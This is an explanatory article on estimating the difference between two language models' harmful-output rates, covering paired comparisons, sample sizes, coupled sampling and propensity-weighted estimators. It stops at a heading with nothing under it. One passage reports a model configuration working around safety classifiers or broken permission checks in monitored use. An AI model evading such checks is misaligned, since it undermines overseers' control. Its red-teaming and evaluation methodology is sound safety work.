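# Comparing two language models' harmful-output rates with propensity-weighted estimators

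## What an ordinary comparison on shared prompts costs

A language model's harmful-output rate is the probability that it gives a harmful response, averaged over a set or distribution of prompts. Developers compare these rates when they replace one model with another, because the new model (the candidate) should not respond harmfully more often than the current one (the baseline). The usual method is to run both models on the same prompts, label the responses and subtract one rate from the other. Propensity-weighted estimators are meant to estimate the same difference with fewer labels. They use the probability that each model assigns to a response, called its propensity. They come from A/B testing and from off-policy evaluation, which uses records collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed. How many labels they can save depends on how many the ordinary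 comparison needs.

Developers and outside testers use such comparisons to judge which models are safer. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that "safer than its predecessor" means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with the firm's own adversarial one and gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. A harmful-output rate reflects only the first of these, so a model that refused every request would have a rate of zero despite being useless.

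### The paired difference

The developer starts with a list of prompts. Each model generates a response by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one at random, appending it and repeating until the response ends. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A person or an automated judge then labels each response 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The developer wants to know whether the candidate's harmful-output rate, p_A, exceeds the baseline's, p_B. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) express engineering choices of this kind as the difference in an average outcome between two versions of a system, where the outcome can be a safety metric.

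With n prompts and one response from each model to each prompt, the ordinary estimator is the paired difference:

D = (1/n) × the sum over prompts of (candidate's label − baseline's label)

An estimator's bias is the gap between the true value and the estimator's average over many repetitions of the experiment. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size.

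D is unbiased as long as the labels are right. If the labels are systematically wrong, more data does not remove the bias. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated judge that favours long responses, where extra judged examples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With trusted labels, the only difficulty is variance.

### How many responses a test needs

A label that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Suppose for now that the two labels on a prompt are unrelated, so that their variances add. The number of responses needed from each model is then

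n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, which falsely finds a difference in 5% of comparisons between equally harmful models. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power.

If the baseline's harmful-output rate is 1% and the candidate's is 0.5%, the variances are 0.0099 and 0.004975, which sum to 0.014875. Dividing that by the squared gap, 0.000025, gives 595. Multiplying by 7.85 (the square of 2.80, before rounding) gives about 4,700 responses from each model, or about 9,400 labelled responses in all. The result depends on only about 70 harmful responses, of which the developer can expect around 47 from the baseline and 23 from the candidate.

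That count of 70 barely changes as harm gets rarer, so the number of responses needed grows quickly. For a candidate at half the baseline's rate, n is roughly 47 divided by p_B when the rates are small. The test needs about 430 responses from each model to tell 10% from 5%, 47,000 to tell 0.1% from 0.05%, and 470,000 to tell 0.01% from 0.005%. Narrowing the gap increases n even faster, because n is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Telling 1% from 0.8% takes about 35,000 responses from each model.

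### Rates in published evaluations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares five of the company's models on shared prompts, which were single-turn harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports the share of harmless responses, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the harmful-output rate. Through the API with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), Fable 5.1 had a rate of 5.33% (± 0.73 points), against 3.66% (± 0.16) for Claude Opus 5 and 2.91% (± 0.20) for Claude Mythos 5. On claude.ai, where a system prompt applies, Fable 5.1 had a lower rate than Opus 5, at 0.47% (± 0.08) against 1.46% (± 0.14). The result of comparing two models therefore holds only for the prompts used, including the system prompt.

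Opus 5.5 followed later in September. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), its overall single-turn harmless rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. On requests sent through the API that could reinforce disordered eating, Opus 5.5 responded harmfully 4.36% of the time, compared with 3.11% for Opus 5 (Anthropic, Transparency Hub, 2026).

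If these published rates were the true ones, the formula above would give the following requirements for 80% power.

| Comparison | Harmful-output rates | Responses needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, claude.ai | 0.47% and 1.46% | about 1,500 |
| Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, disordered eating, API | 4.36% and 3.11% | about 3,600 |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, API | 3.66% and 3.33% | about 49,000 |
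| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, claude.ai | 0.47% and 0.46% | about 7.3 million |

Nobody needs to resolve the last row, since a gap of a hundredth of a point hardly matters. The third row is harder to dismiss, because a developer might well care about a gap of a third of a point. Anthropic's margins suggest that it does label responses on this scale. If its margin of 0.14 points around 1.46% is a 95% interval on independent responses, it corresponds to about 28,000 responses, which is only practical with automated grading.

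All these prompts request harm, and harmful outputs are much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use found Fable 5.1's sister configuration working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, detecting a halving takes hundreds of thousands of labels. Successes in attack tests can be nearly as rare. Anthropic ran 54 scenarios 200 times each against Claude Haiku 5.5, using an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded.

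Small tests for rare harm often find no harmful responses, and it is easy to read too much into that result. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in an election-integrity test. With one response per request, a model with a true harmful-response rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of the same result, so finding no harmful responses on 300 prompts cannot distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%.

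### What sharing the prompts removes

The calculation so far gave no credit for using the same prompts for both models. To see what the credit is worth, let a(x) be the probability that the candidate responds harmfully to prompt x, and b(x) the same for the baseline. Their averages over prompts are p_A and p_B. If the two models sample independently, the variance of the paired difference splits as follows:

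Var(D) = (1/n) × { Var[a(x) − b(x)] + E[a(x)(1 − a(x))] + E[b(x)(1 − b(x))] }

where E is the average over prompts. The term Var[a(x) − b(x)] comes from the choice of prompts: another list drawn from the same source would have a somewhat different average gap. The remaining terms come from the random sampling of responses, and they would stay even if the developer used every prompt in existence. (When the developer wants a verdict only on the particular list at hand, the prompt term drops out and the sampling terms are all there is.)

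If each model had received its own list of prompts, the bracket would be p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B), as in the sample-size formula. Sharing the list subtracts 2 × Cov[a(x), b(x)], twice the covariance of the two models' per-prompt rates. If the list happens to contain many prompts that tend to elicit harmful outputs from both models, both observed rates rise, and the shared increase cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Sharing the list does not reduce the random variation in which outputs the models produce for a given prompt.

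Two invented prompt sets show how much the benefit can vary. Both have p_B = 1% and p_A = 0.5%. In the concentrated set, all harmful responses come from 1% of the prompts, on which the baseline always responds harmfully and the candidate does so half the time. In the scattered set, 10% of the prompts can produce harmful responses, and on each of these the baseline responds harmfully with probability 10% and the candidate with probability 5%.

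| Labelled responses needed from each model | Concentrated harm | Scattered harm |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt lists | 4,670 | 4,670 |
| Shared prompts, one response each | 1,560 | 4,390 |
| Shared prompts, ten responses each | 8,560 (on 856 prompts) | 5,020 (on 502 prompts) |

Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number of labels needed by two thirds when harm is concentrated and by 6% when it is scattered. In the scattered set, over 98% of the variance is sampling noise. A prompt that drew a harmful output from the baseline would draw one from the candidate in the same round only one time in twenty, so the comparison has very little shared variation to cancel.

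Real models look more like the scattered set, at least judging by the results Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. First they took each model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to every request and counted the requests that yielded at least one harmful answer, as scored by an automated judge. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% (a single request) to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. For most of the prompts that can elicit a harmful answer from these models, such answers are rare.

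Sharing prompts may still help, because a count of prompts that ever go wrong doesn't show how much of the average rate comes from the worst few. A handful of prompts at 50% can outweigh hundreds at 0.01%. The developer can check this from the paired data. With one response from each model per prompt, only prompts where the two labels differ contribute to D. Suppose 4,400 prompts yield 44 harmful responses from the baseline and 22 from the candidate, and two prompts appear on both lists. That leaves 42 prompts where only the baseline erred and 20 where only the candidate did. The difference is −22/4,400, or −0.5 points, with a standard error of about √62/4,400, or 0.18 points, and a 95% interval from −0.85 to −0.15. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the same two counts and gives (42 − 20)²/62 = 7.8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. Two overlaps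 among 66 harmful responses suggests that the harm is scattered across prompts. Twenty overlaps would suggest that it is concentrated, and the developer would then need far fewer prompts.

### Repeated sampling

Good test prompts take experts time to write, so evaluators often draw several responses to each. Anthropic, for instance, gives its models 61 harmful coding requests and runs each one 10 times. With m prompts and k responses from each model per prompt, the variance becomes

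Var(D) = (1/m) × { Var[a(x) − b(x)] + (1/k) × (E[a(x)(1 − a(x))] + E[b(x)(1 − b(x))]) }

Drawing k responses per prompt divides the sampling terms by k but leaves the prompt term unchanged. For a fixed total of labelled responses, it is therefore never better than using fresh prompts, when those are available. The last row of the table shows the effect of drawing ten responses per prompt. Under scattered harm, this cuts the number of prompts from 4,390 to 502 and raises the number of labels by only 14%, which is worthwhile when prompts are scarce. Under concentrated harm, the same design needs over five times as many labels, because repeated responses to a prompt mostly give the same result as the first.

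In the scattered set, no amount of repetition reaches 80% power with fewer than about 71 prompts, because the choice of prompts alone contributes too much noise. Even that figure is slightly optimistic, since the formulas assume roughly normal errors and only about seven of those prompts would elicit any harm. Wording is another concern with short lists, because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary, non-adversarial rewrites of a request could shift its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

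Two mistakes are common with repeated samples. One is to treat all mk pairs of labels as independent, instead of averaging the labels within each prompt and computing the standard error from the spread of those averages. With concentrated harm and ten repeats, this mistake makes the standard error less than half of what it should be. The other is to replace the harmful-output rate, which has the same meaning for every k, with the share of prompts that get at least one harmful response in k tries. That share rises with k, and it can rise at different speeds for different models. Angell and colleagues observed a Llama and a Qwen model switch places on this measure after 1,000 samples per prompt.

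### Giving both models the same random numbers

Most of the variance comes from the random draw of responses, so one might try to reduce it by having the two models share that randomness as well as the prompts. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this with the Gumbel-max method, a common way to draw the next token. The method adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total. In coupled generation, both models receive the same random numbers at each step, which in practice means running them with the same random seed. They pick the same token wherever their next-token probabilities agree, so two identical models would produce identical responses. Each model's own distribution of responses is unchanged, so D remains unbiased.

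For a given prompt, the variance of the difference under independent sampling equals the variance under coupling plus twice the covariance between the two coupled labels. If the models tend to produce harmful responses on the same random numbers, the covariance is positive and coupling reduces the variance. Perfect coupling, where every random draw that makes the candidate's response harmful also makes the baseline's harmful, would cut the responses needed per model in the scattered example from 4,390 to 1,560. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that a suitable sampler reaches this limit when only two one-token answers are possible. They also point out that the evaluator could then skip sampling and read the two probabilities directly from the models.

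In a comparison of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, coupling reached the same estimation error with 40% fewer samples. The saving rose to 75% for sufficiently similar models. For very different models, both the correlation and the saving were essentially zero.

These experiments measured accuracy, mostly on questions with a one-letter answer. Harmful responses can be hundreds of tokens long, and once two responses differ in a single token, the models are continuing different texts, so the coupling may well weaken as the responses continue. The method also assumes that both models use the same token vocabulary and that the evaluator controls the sampler. A developer comparing a candidate with the baseline it was fine-tuned from meets these conditions and seems to have little reason not to fix the seed.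 If the two responses are identical, one label covers both, a saving that the published figures do not include.

Coupled sampling can change which model ranks highest when evaluators report win rates, meaning how often a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models in which the third ranks highest under independent sampling and the first ranks highest under coupled sampling, however many samples one draws. Coupling does not change the expected difference between two harmful-output rates, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages regardless of how the two labels depend on each other.

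### Three separate costs

Generating a response, labelling it and computing its probability under the other model take very different amounts of resources, and a method that needs less of one operation may need more of another.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 500-token response to a 200-token prompt costs about 2.2 cents, so the 9,400 responses in the worked example cost about $200.

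To compute a response's probability under the other model, the evaluator feeds in the prompt and the finished response, and the model processes all the tokens in one pass without generating any. The evaluator then adds up the log probabilities of the response's tokens. If this is priced like reading input, the 700 tokens cost about half a cent, a quarter of the price of generating the response. List prices are only a rough guide to what a developer pays on its own hardware, but scoring a response is reliably cheaper than generating it.

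Trusted labels cost far more than either. If an expert needs three minutes per response, 9,400 responses take 470 hours. Labelling needs this care because what counts as harmful is a matter of judgement. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and many of the flagged responses from Fable 5.1 counted as harmful because of their procedural detail, even though they actively discouraged drug use. Labelling errors also increase the number of responses needed. If a labeller wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a baseline with a true harmful-output rate of 1% appears to have a rate of roughly 2%, and comparing it with a candidate at 0.5% then takes about 11,000 responses from each model instead of 4,700. The labelled response is therefore the natural unit of cost.

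A developer who tests a series of candidates needs to label the baseline's responses only once, because those labels remain valid as long as the prompts and the definition of harm stay the same. In an ordinary comparison, though, each new candidate needs its own labels. Even a developer who knew the baseline's rate p_B exactly would need about 1,600 fresh labels to show that a candidate at 0.5% differs from a baseline at 1%. The developer could avoid collecting them if the old labels could be reused, each weighted by how much more or less probable the candidate makes that response than the baseline does.

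## Estimating the candidate's rate from the baseline's responses

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) reuses the labels on the baseline's responses to estimate the candidate's rate. The developer multiplies each label by the response's importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of giving the response divided by the baseline's, and averages the results. Horvitz and Thompson introduced the idea in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely to be selected than others. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether it could spare developers from collecting new human feedback for every new language model. Their feedback was rankings of responses rather than harm labels, but the weights work the same way.

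### The identity and its two conditions

Let A(y|x) and B(y|x) be the probabilities that the candidate and the baseline give response y to prompt x, and let h(x,y) be the response's label. The candidate's harmful-output rate on that prompt is then

a(x) = the sum over y of A(y|x) × h(x,y)

= the sum over y of B(y|x) × [A(y|x) / B(y|x)] × h(x,y)

= the average of w(x,y) × h(x,y) over responses drawn from the baseline

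where w(x,y) = A(y|x) / B(y|x) is the weight. The middle line multiplies and divides by B(y|x), which changes nothing. The last line follows because the baseline produces response y with probability B(y|x). Averaging over prompts as well gives p_A, so with n labelled baseline responses the IPS estimate of p_A is (1/n) × the sum of w × h. It is unbiased under two conditions.

One condition is that the developer knows the response's probability under both models. The developer subtracts the response's total log probability under the baseline from its total under the candidate. This gives the log ratio ℓ, and the weight is e^ℓ, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) defines it for language models. Errors multiply from token to token, so if the recorded probability ratio is 0.1% too high at every token, the weight of a 500-token response is 65% too high.

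The other condition is that the baseline must be able to produce every harmful response that the candidate can. This is a condition on support, the set of responses a model can produce. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, notes that it applies only where the averaged quantity is not zero. Here that quantity is the label, which is zero for harmless responses, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the candidate gives harmless responses that the baseline never would.

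### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, a refusal and two harmful ones.

| Response | Candidate's probability | Baseline's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| First harmful response | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Second harmful response | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The candidate's rate is 3% and the baseline's is 4%. Among 10,000 baseline responses, the developer can expect 200 copies of each harmful response. Copies of the first count in full and copies of the second count half, which makes 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. That is the candidate's rate, although the candidate produced none of the responses. (With three possible responses, the developer could simply label each one once and add up the probabilities. Real models have far too many possible responses for that.)

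To estimate the difference p_A − p_B, the developer subtracts the baseline's observed rate, which is the plain average of the same labels. The estimate becomes

(1/n) × the sum of (w − 1) × h

Refusals add nothing to this sum because their label is zero. The first harmful response also adds nothing, because both models give it equally often. Each copy of the second harmful response adds −0.5, and these copies make up 2% of the baseline's responses. The expected estimate is therefore −1 percentage point, which is the true difference.

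Ignoring the harmful response that is equally likely under both models removes most of the noise. Each term has a variance of 0.0049, so the sample-size formula for 80% power gives about 385 labelled responses, all from the baseline. An ordinary comparison on this prompt would need about 5,300 from each model. The figure of 385 is rough because a sample of that size would contain only about eight copies of the second harmful response, but the difference between 385 and 5,300 is far too large for that to matter.

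If the two models are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimated difference between their rates is exactly zero in every sample. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2026) contrasts this with the ordinary difference in means, whose variance does not shrink even when a system is compared with itself. For example, if a developer ran one model twice on 4,700 prompts and its harmful-output rate was 1%, the difference between the two observed rates would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

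### Labels from a third model

The labelled responses need not come from the baseline. They could come from an older model that preceded both, or from one that the developer made less safe on purpose. If C(y|x) is the third model's probability of a response, the estimate of the difference is

(1/n) × the sum of [A(y|x) − B(y|x)] / C(y|x) × h(x,y)

*Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) introduced this estimator as Δ-IPS for recommender systems. A company often wants to know whether a new recommender would outperform the one in production, and has data from a third that chooses more randomly than either. If the data come from the production system itself, Δ-IPS reduces to the average of (w − 1) × h.

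Δ-IPS is the difference between two IPS estimates computed from the same responses, so its variance is

Var(candidate's estimate) + Var(baseline's estimate) − 2 × Cov(the two estimates)

The difference between the two rates can be estimated more precisely than the candidate's rate if the variance of the baseline's estimate is less than twice the covariance between the two estimates. It can be estimated more precisely than either rate if twice the covariance exceeds both variances. When the variances are equal, both conditions require a correlation above 0.5.

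Suppose an older model gives each of the two harmful responses in the example with probability 5%. The variance per labelled response is then 0.0091 for the candidate's rate and 0.0144 for the baseline's, and the covariance is 0.0108, so the variance of the difference is only 0.0019. Most of the noise cancels because both estimates use the same responses, much as some of it cancels when two models are given the same prompts.

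Jeunen and Ustimenko tested the idea in two simulations, each repeated 1,000 times. In the first, a recommender chose among 5, 10 or 15 items, and the evaluator compared two learned recommenders using between 800 and 1.6 million records from a third. The pairwise estimators had more power than separate estimates of the two values. In the second, each action was a list of five numbers and the true difference was only 0.005. The pairwise estimators could detect this difference, but separate estimates did not detect it in any setting.

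Δ-IPS gives the same estimate as subtracting two IPS estimates, but its confidence interval is better because it takes the covariance into account. Part of the reported gain also comes from the comparison method. For the separate estimates, Jeunen and Ustimenko counted a difference as significant only if the two 95% intervals did not overlap, which is stricter than a 5% test of the difference. The simulations also involved a choice among only 15 items, far fewer than the number of possible paragraphs. They support the advice to estimate the difference directly, but they give little indication of how many labels it would save for language models.

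A variant that subtracts a constant from every label before weighting it performed best in the first simulation. The subtraction adds no bias, because the two models' weights have the same average and the constant cancels. The best constant is an average of the labels that counts a response more when the two models' weights for it differ more. If harm is rare even among the responses that count most, the constant is close to zero and the variant hardly differs from plain Δ-IPS.

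### Self-normalised weights

When the baseline can produce everything the candidate can, the weights average 1 over many baseline responses. In a particular sample they may average 1.3 or 0.7, which tends to make the IPS estimate too high or too low, respectively. Self-normalised IPS corrects for this by dividing the sum of w × h by the sum of the weights instead of by n. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) explains that the result always lies between the smallest and the largest observed label. A self-normalised rate therefore cannot exceed 100%, unlike a plain IPS estimate.

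This estimate has a small bias, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) gives a bias of order 1/n, so it shrinks faster than the standard error, which is of order 1/√n. In the three-response example with 1,000 baseline responses, the bias is about 0.0005 percentage points and the standard error about 0.5 points. Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022) reduce the bias further in *BR-SNIS* by resampling the same responses, but this hardly seems worth doing when comparing harm rates.

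A bigger drawback is that self-normalising needs the baseline to support the candidate's harmless responses as well as its harmful ones, as Owen points out. Suppose half of the candidate's responses are refusals in a new wording that the baseline never uses. The weights then average 0.5 instead of 1, and the self-normalised estimate is 6% when the true rate is 3%. Plain IPS still gives 3%, because refusals have a label of zero whatever their wording. Fine-tuning can easily change how a model refuses, so plain IPS looks like the better default when the probabilities are exact. Self-normalising is more useful when the developer knows the weights only up to a constant factor.

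### Harm that the baseline never produces

Suppose the candidate also gives a third harmful response with probability 0.03, which the baseline never gives, and its probability of refusing falls to 0.94. The candidate's true rate is now 6%, two percentage points higher than the baseline's 4%. The baseline's responses still include only the first two harmful responses, with the same weights as before, so the IPS estimate is still 3% and the candidate appears one percentage point safer than the baseline.

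Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove the general result that the bias of IPS is minus the average reward the new system would earn from actions the old one never takes. With harm labels in place of rewards, the estimate is too low by the candidate's full probability of giving harmful responses outside the baseline's support. Labels are never negative, so missing support can only make a candidate look safer than it is. Labelling more baseline responses does not help, because the baseline never produces the missing response. In a very large sample, the average weight would settle at 0.97 instead of 1. The developer could infer from this that 3% of the candidate's responses are missing from the data, but not whether they are harmful.

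The problem gets worse when a developer uses IPS to choose among several candidates. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good system averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad system's actions are missing from the data, choosing the system with the highest estimated reward may select the bad one even with unlimited data, because IPS counts each missing action as 0, the best possible reward. IPS also counts unseen harmful responses as 0, the label for harmless ones, so a developer who picked the candidate with the lowest estimated rate would tend to favour candidates whose harmful responses are missing from the data.

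The remedy is to label some of the candidate's own responses and pool them with the baseline's. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) does this by treating the mixture of both systems in an A/B test as the third model in Δ-IPS.

Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, unless the sampler cuts off improbable tokens. Very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the baseline gives the third harmful response once in 100,000 tries, so that its weight is 3,000. IPS is now unbiased, but a sample of 5,000 baseline responses has a 95% chance of missing that response, which puts the estimate near 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 3.4%. In most of the other samples, the response appears once and adds 60 percentage points, raising the estimate to about 63%. The estimates average 6% over many repetitions, but no single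 estimate is close to 6%.

The interval does not show the problem, because the developer computes it from the same responses, which lack the important one. In the example, the computed standard error is usually 0.2 points, while the true one is 13 points. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) caution against using the variance within the sample to decide whether such an estimate has converged. They also show that when the sample is much too small, the estimated probability of a rare event is more likely to be too low than too high.

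A baseline that responds harmfully more often than the candidate can still give a very poor estimate of the candidate's rate. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem, which they call under-coverage: the sampling model gives too little probability to some of the harmful responses that matter for the target. Owen shows a simple version with two random variables, where the rare event is that at least one of them exceeds 6. An adaptive method learned to sample large values of one variable and neglected the other, and its estimate was about half the true probability. Similarly, a baseline that often gives dangerous medical advice provides many harmful responses to reweight, but hardly any information about a candidate that has started to write malware.

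When the baseline is much safer than the candidate, it produces almost no harmful responses to reweight. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, observe that n responses from a model with harm probability q contain no harmful response with probability (1 − q)^n, in which case the estimate is zero. If the baseline responds harmfully once in a million tries and the candidate once in a hundred, 10,000 baseline responses give an estimate of zero 99% of the time. The same number of candidate responses would contain about 100 harmful ones. IPS is thus least reliable when the new model is much worse than the old one, which is the most important case to detect in a safety comparison.

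### When an old label is worth more than a new one

Even with full support, a baseline label may carry more or less information about the candidate than a fresh label would. Owen gives an identity that makes the comparison simple: the average of w² × h over the baseline's responses equals the average of w × h over the candidate's. The variance of a single weighted label is therefore

p_A × (average weight on the candidate's harmful responses) − p_A²

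A fresh label on a candidate response has variance p_A − p_A². Reusing the baseline's responses estimates the candidate's rate more efficiently per label only if the average weight on the candidate's harmful responses is below 1. In the three-response example, two thirds of the candidate's harmful responses have weight 1 and one third have weight 0.5, so the average is 0.83 and reuse takes about 17% fewer labels than fresh sampling.

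This average is always at least p_A / p_B, so a candidate that is more harmful than its baseline always fails the test, and a safer one passes only if it is safer in roughly the same ways. In the best case, the candidate gives every harmful response half as often as the baseline does. If the candidate's rate is 0.5% and the baseline's is 1%, detecting the difference takes about 780 baseline labels, compared with about 1,600 fresh candidate labels when the developer already knows the baseline's rate, and 9,400 labels when both models need fresh ones.

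Even when the candidate's overall rate is lower than the baseline's, estimating it from baseline responses can take more labels than sampling the candidate directly. Suppose the baseline gives one harmful response with probability 3.9% and another with probability 0.1%, and the candidate never gives the first but gives the second with probability 1%. The candidate's rate is a quarter of the baseline's, but its only harmful response has a weight of 10, so estimating its rate from baseline responses takes ten times as many labels.

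Reuse is more attractive than this rule suggests, for two reasons. First, old labels cost nothing more, so even inefficient ones can be worth using. If the average weight is 3, 28,000 labelled baseline responses are worth about 9,300 fresh candidate labels. Second, the requirement is looser for estimating the difference than for estimating the candidate's own rate, because an ordinary comparison has to divide its labels between two models. When harm is rare and scattered, the average of (w − 1) × h needs fewer labels than fresh pairs as long as the average weight on the candidate's harmful responses is below 4 + p_B / p_A, which is 5 for two equally harmful models. The average weight can easily exceed that limit for long responses, since their weights are products of hundreds of token ratios. *OTROPE* (2026) describes such ratios as highly unstable.

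The best evidence that reweighting can work on real language models comes from a case designed to meet the rule. To estimate how often a model responds harmfully to a given prompt, Angell and colleagues sampled from a less safe version of the same model, which they made by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then reweighted the labels to estimate the original model's rate. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. To keep the variance low, they tuned how strongly they shifted the activations and how much of the original model they mixed in. A baseline that happens to be less safe than its successor has not been tuned this way, so a developer should not expect savings that large when evaluating an ordinary model upgrade.

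## Pooling labelled responses from both models

Unlike IPS, an ordinary comparison already includes the candidate's own responses. The pooled weighted estimator uses the same labelled responses as the paired difference and changes only the calculation. Sakhi and colleagues developed it for A/B tests, in which a company shows its current system to one group of users and a new system to another, then subtracts one group's average outcome from the other's.

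### A bounded weight with a correction

In the IPS estimate of the difference, each harmful baseline response counts w − 1, which has no upper limit. Sakhi and colleagues replace w − 1 with a bounded function f(w), so that no single response can dominate the estimate. This introduces a bias, because harmful responses that the candidate strongly favours now count for too little. The candidate's own responses can make up the shortfall. With n labelled responses from each model, the estimator is

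(1/n) × the sum over baseline responses of f(w) × h

\+ (1/n) × the sum over candidate responses of [1 − (1 + f(w)) / w] × h

where w is the candidate's probability of the response divided by the baseline's, in both sums. (The paper's printed definition of its weight w_A is the inverse of the ratio that its later formulas need. Its final formula, which treats all the responses as draws from a mixture of the two systems, avoids the problem.)

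If the candidate gives a particular harmful response with probability A and the baseline gives it with probability B, that response adds, on average, B × f(w) to the first sum and A − B × (1 + f(w)) to the second, because A / w = B. Adding the two cancels the f(w) terms and leaves A − B, the response's contribution to the true difference between the two rates.

The cancellation fails only for a response that the candidate never gives. Such a response never appears in the second sum, so its only contribution is B × f(0), from the first. Its true contribution is −B, so f(0) must equal −1. Any bounded f that meets this condition gives an unbiased estimate, even if each model gives some responses that the other never gives.

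If f also satisfies f(1) = 0, every term is zero when the two models are identical, as with IPS. The developer can therefore test the code by comparing a model with itself, which should return zero.

The table shows how much a harmful response counts under four choices of f. In each cell, the first number applies to a copy the baseline wrote and the second to a copy the candidate wrote. IPS is unbounded and appears only for comparison.

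| f(w) | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (paired difference) | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 |
| w − 1 (IPS) | −0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +2,999 / 0 |
| the smaller of w − 1 and 1 (clipped IPS) | −0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +1 / +0.999 |
| (w − 1) / (w + 1) (optimal) | −0.33 / −0.33 | 0 / 0 | +0.999 / +0.999 |

Clipping removes the weight of 2,999, but it wastes data. Sakhi and colleagues point out that the clipped estimator uses none of the candidate's responses if every ratio lies between one half and two.

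We can find the optimal f by considering one response at a time. Suppose each copy from the candidate gets score u and each copy from the baseline gets score v. The estimate is unbiased if A × u + B × v = A − B. The response adds A × u² + B × v² to the average square of the terms, and for a fixed value of A × u + B × v, this is smallest when u and v are equal. Both must then equal (A − B) / (A + B), or (w − 1) / (w + 1). It makes sense for the scores to match, since copies of the same text have the same label whichever model wrote them.

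This choice minimises the average square rather than the variance, which is the average square minus the squared averages. Jeunen lists this among the differences between the paper and his own work. The distinction hardly matters when harm is rare, because the averages are tiny and their squares are even smaller.

### One score for each harmful response

With equal numbers of responses from the two models, the whole construction reduces to one rule. The paired difference scores each harmful response +1 if the candidate wrote it and −1 if the baseline did. The pooled weighted estimator gives it the score

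s = [A(y|x) − B(y|x)] / [A(y|x) + B(y|x)]

whichever model wrote it. In both cases the developer adds up the scores of the harmful responses and divides by n.

The score s always lies between −1 and +1. It is close to +1 for a response that only the candidate is likely to give, close to −1 for one that only the baseline is likely to give, and zero for one that both are equally likely to give. Given only the text of a response, the probability that the candidate wrote it is A / (A + B). The score is the average of +1 (if the candidate wrote the response) and −1 (if the baseline did), weighted by the probability of each.

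The developer can calculate s from the log ratio ℓ alone as the hyperbolic tangent of ℓ/2. If the candidate is 2.7 times as likely to give the response, the log ratio is 1 nat (the unit of natural logarithms) and the score is 0.46. If it is 20 times as likely, the log ratio is 3 nats and the score is 0.91, so the response counts almost as much as it would in the paired difference.

Two other papers reached the same rule by different routes in 2026. Jeunen derived it from Δ-IPS. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, introduced a third algorithm between the two systems. They use the first system's data to compare it with the middle algorithm, use the second system's data to compare the middle algorithm with the second system, and add the two differences. The best middle algorithm takes each action with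 probability 2AB / (A + B), and substituting this into the two comparisons gives every action the score s. Sakhi and colleagues note that earlier work had used the estimator for data from several systems, so their contribution is the proof that it is optimal within their family of estimators.

### The three-response example again

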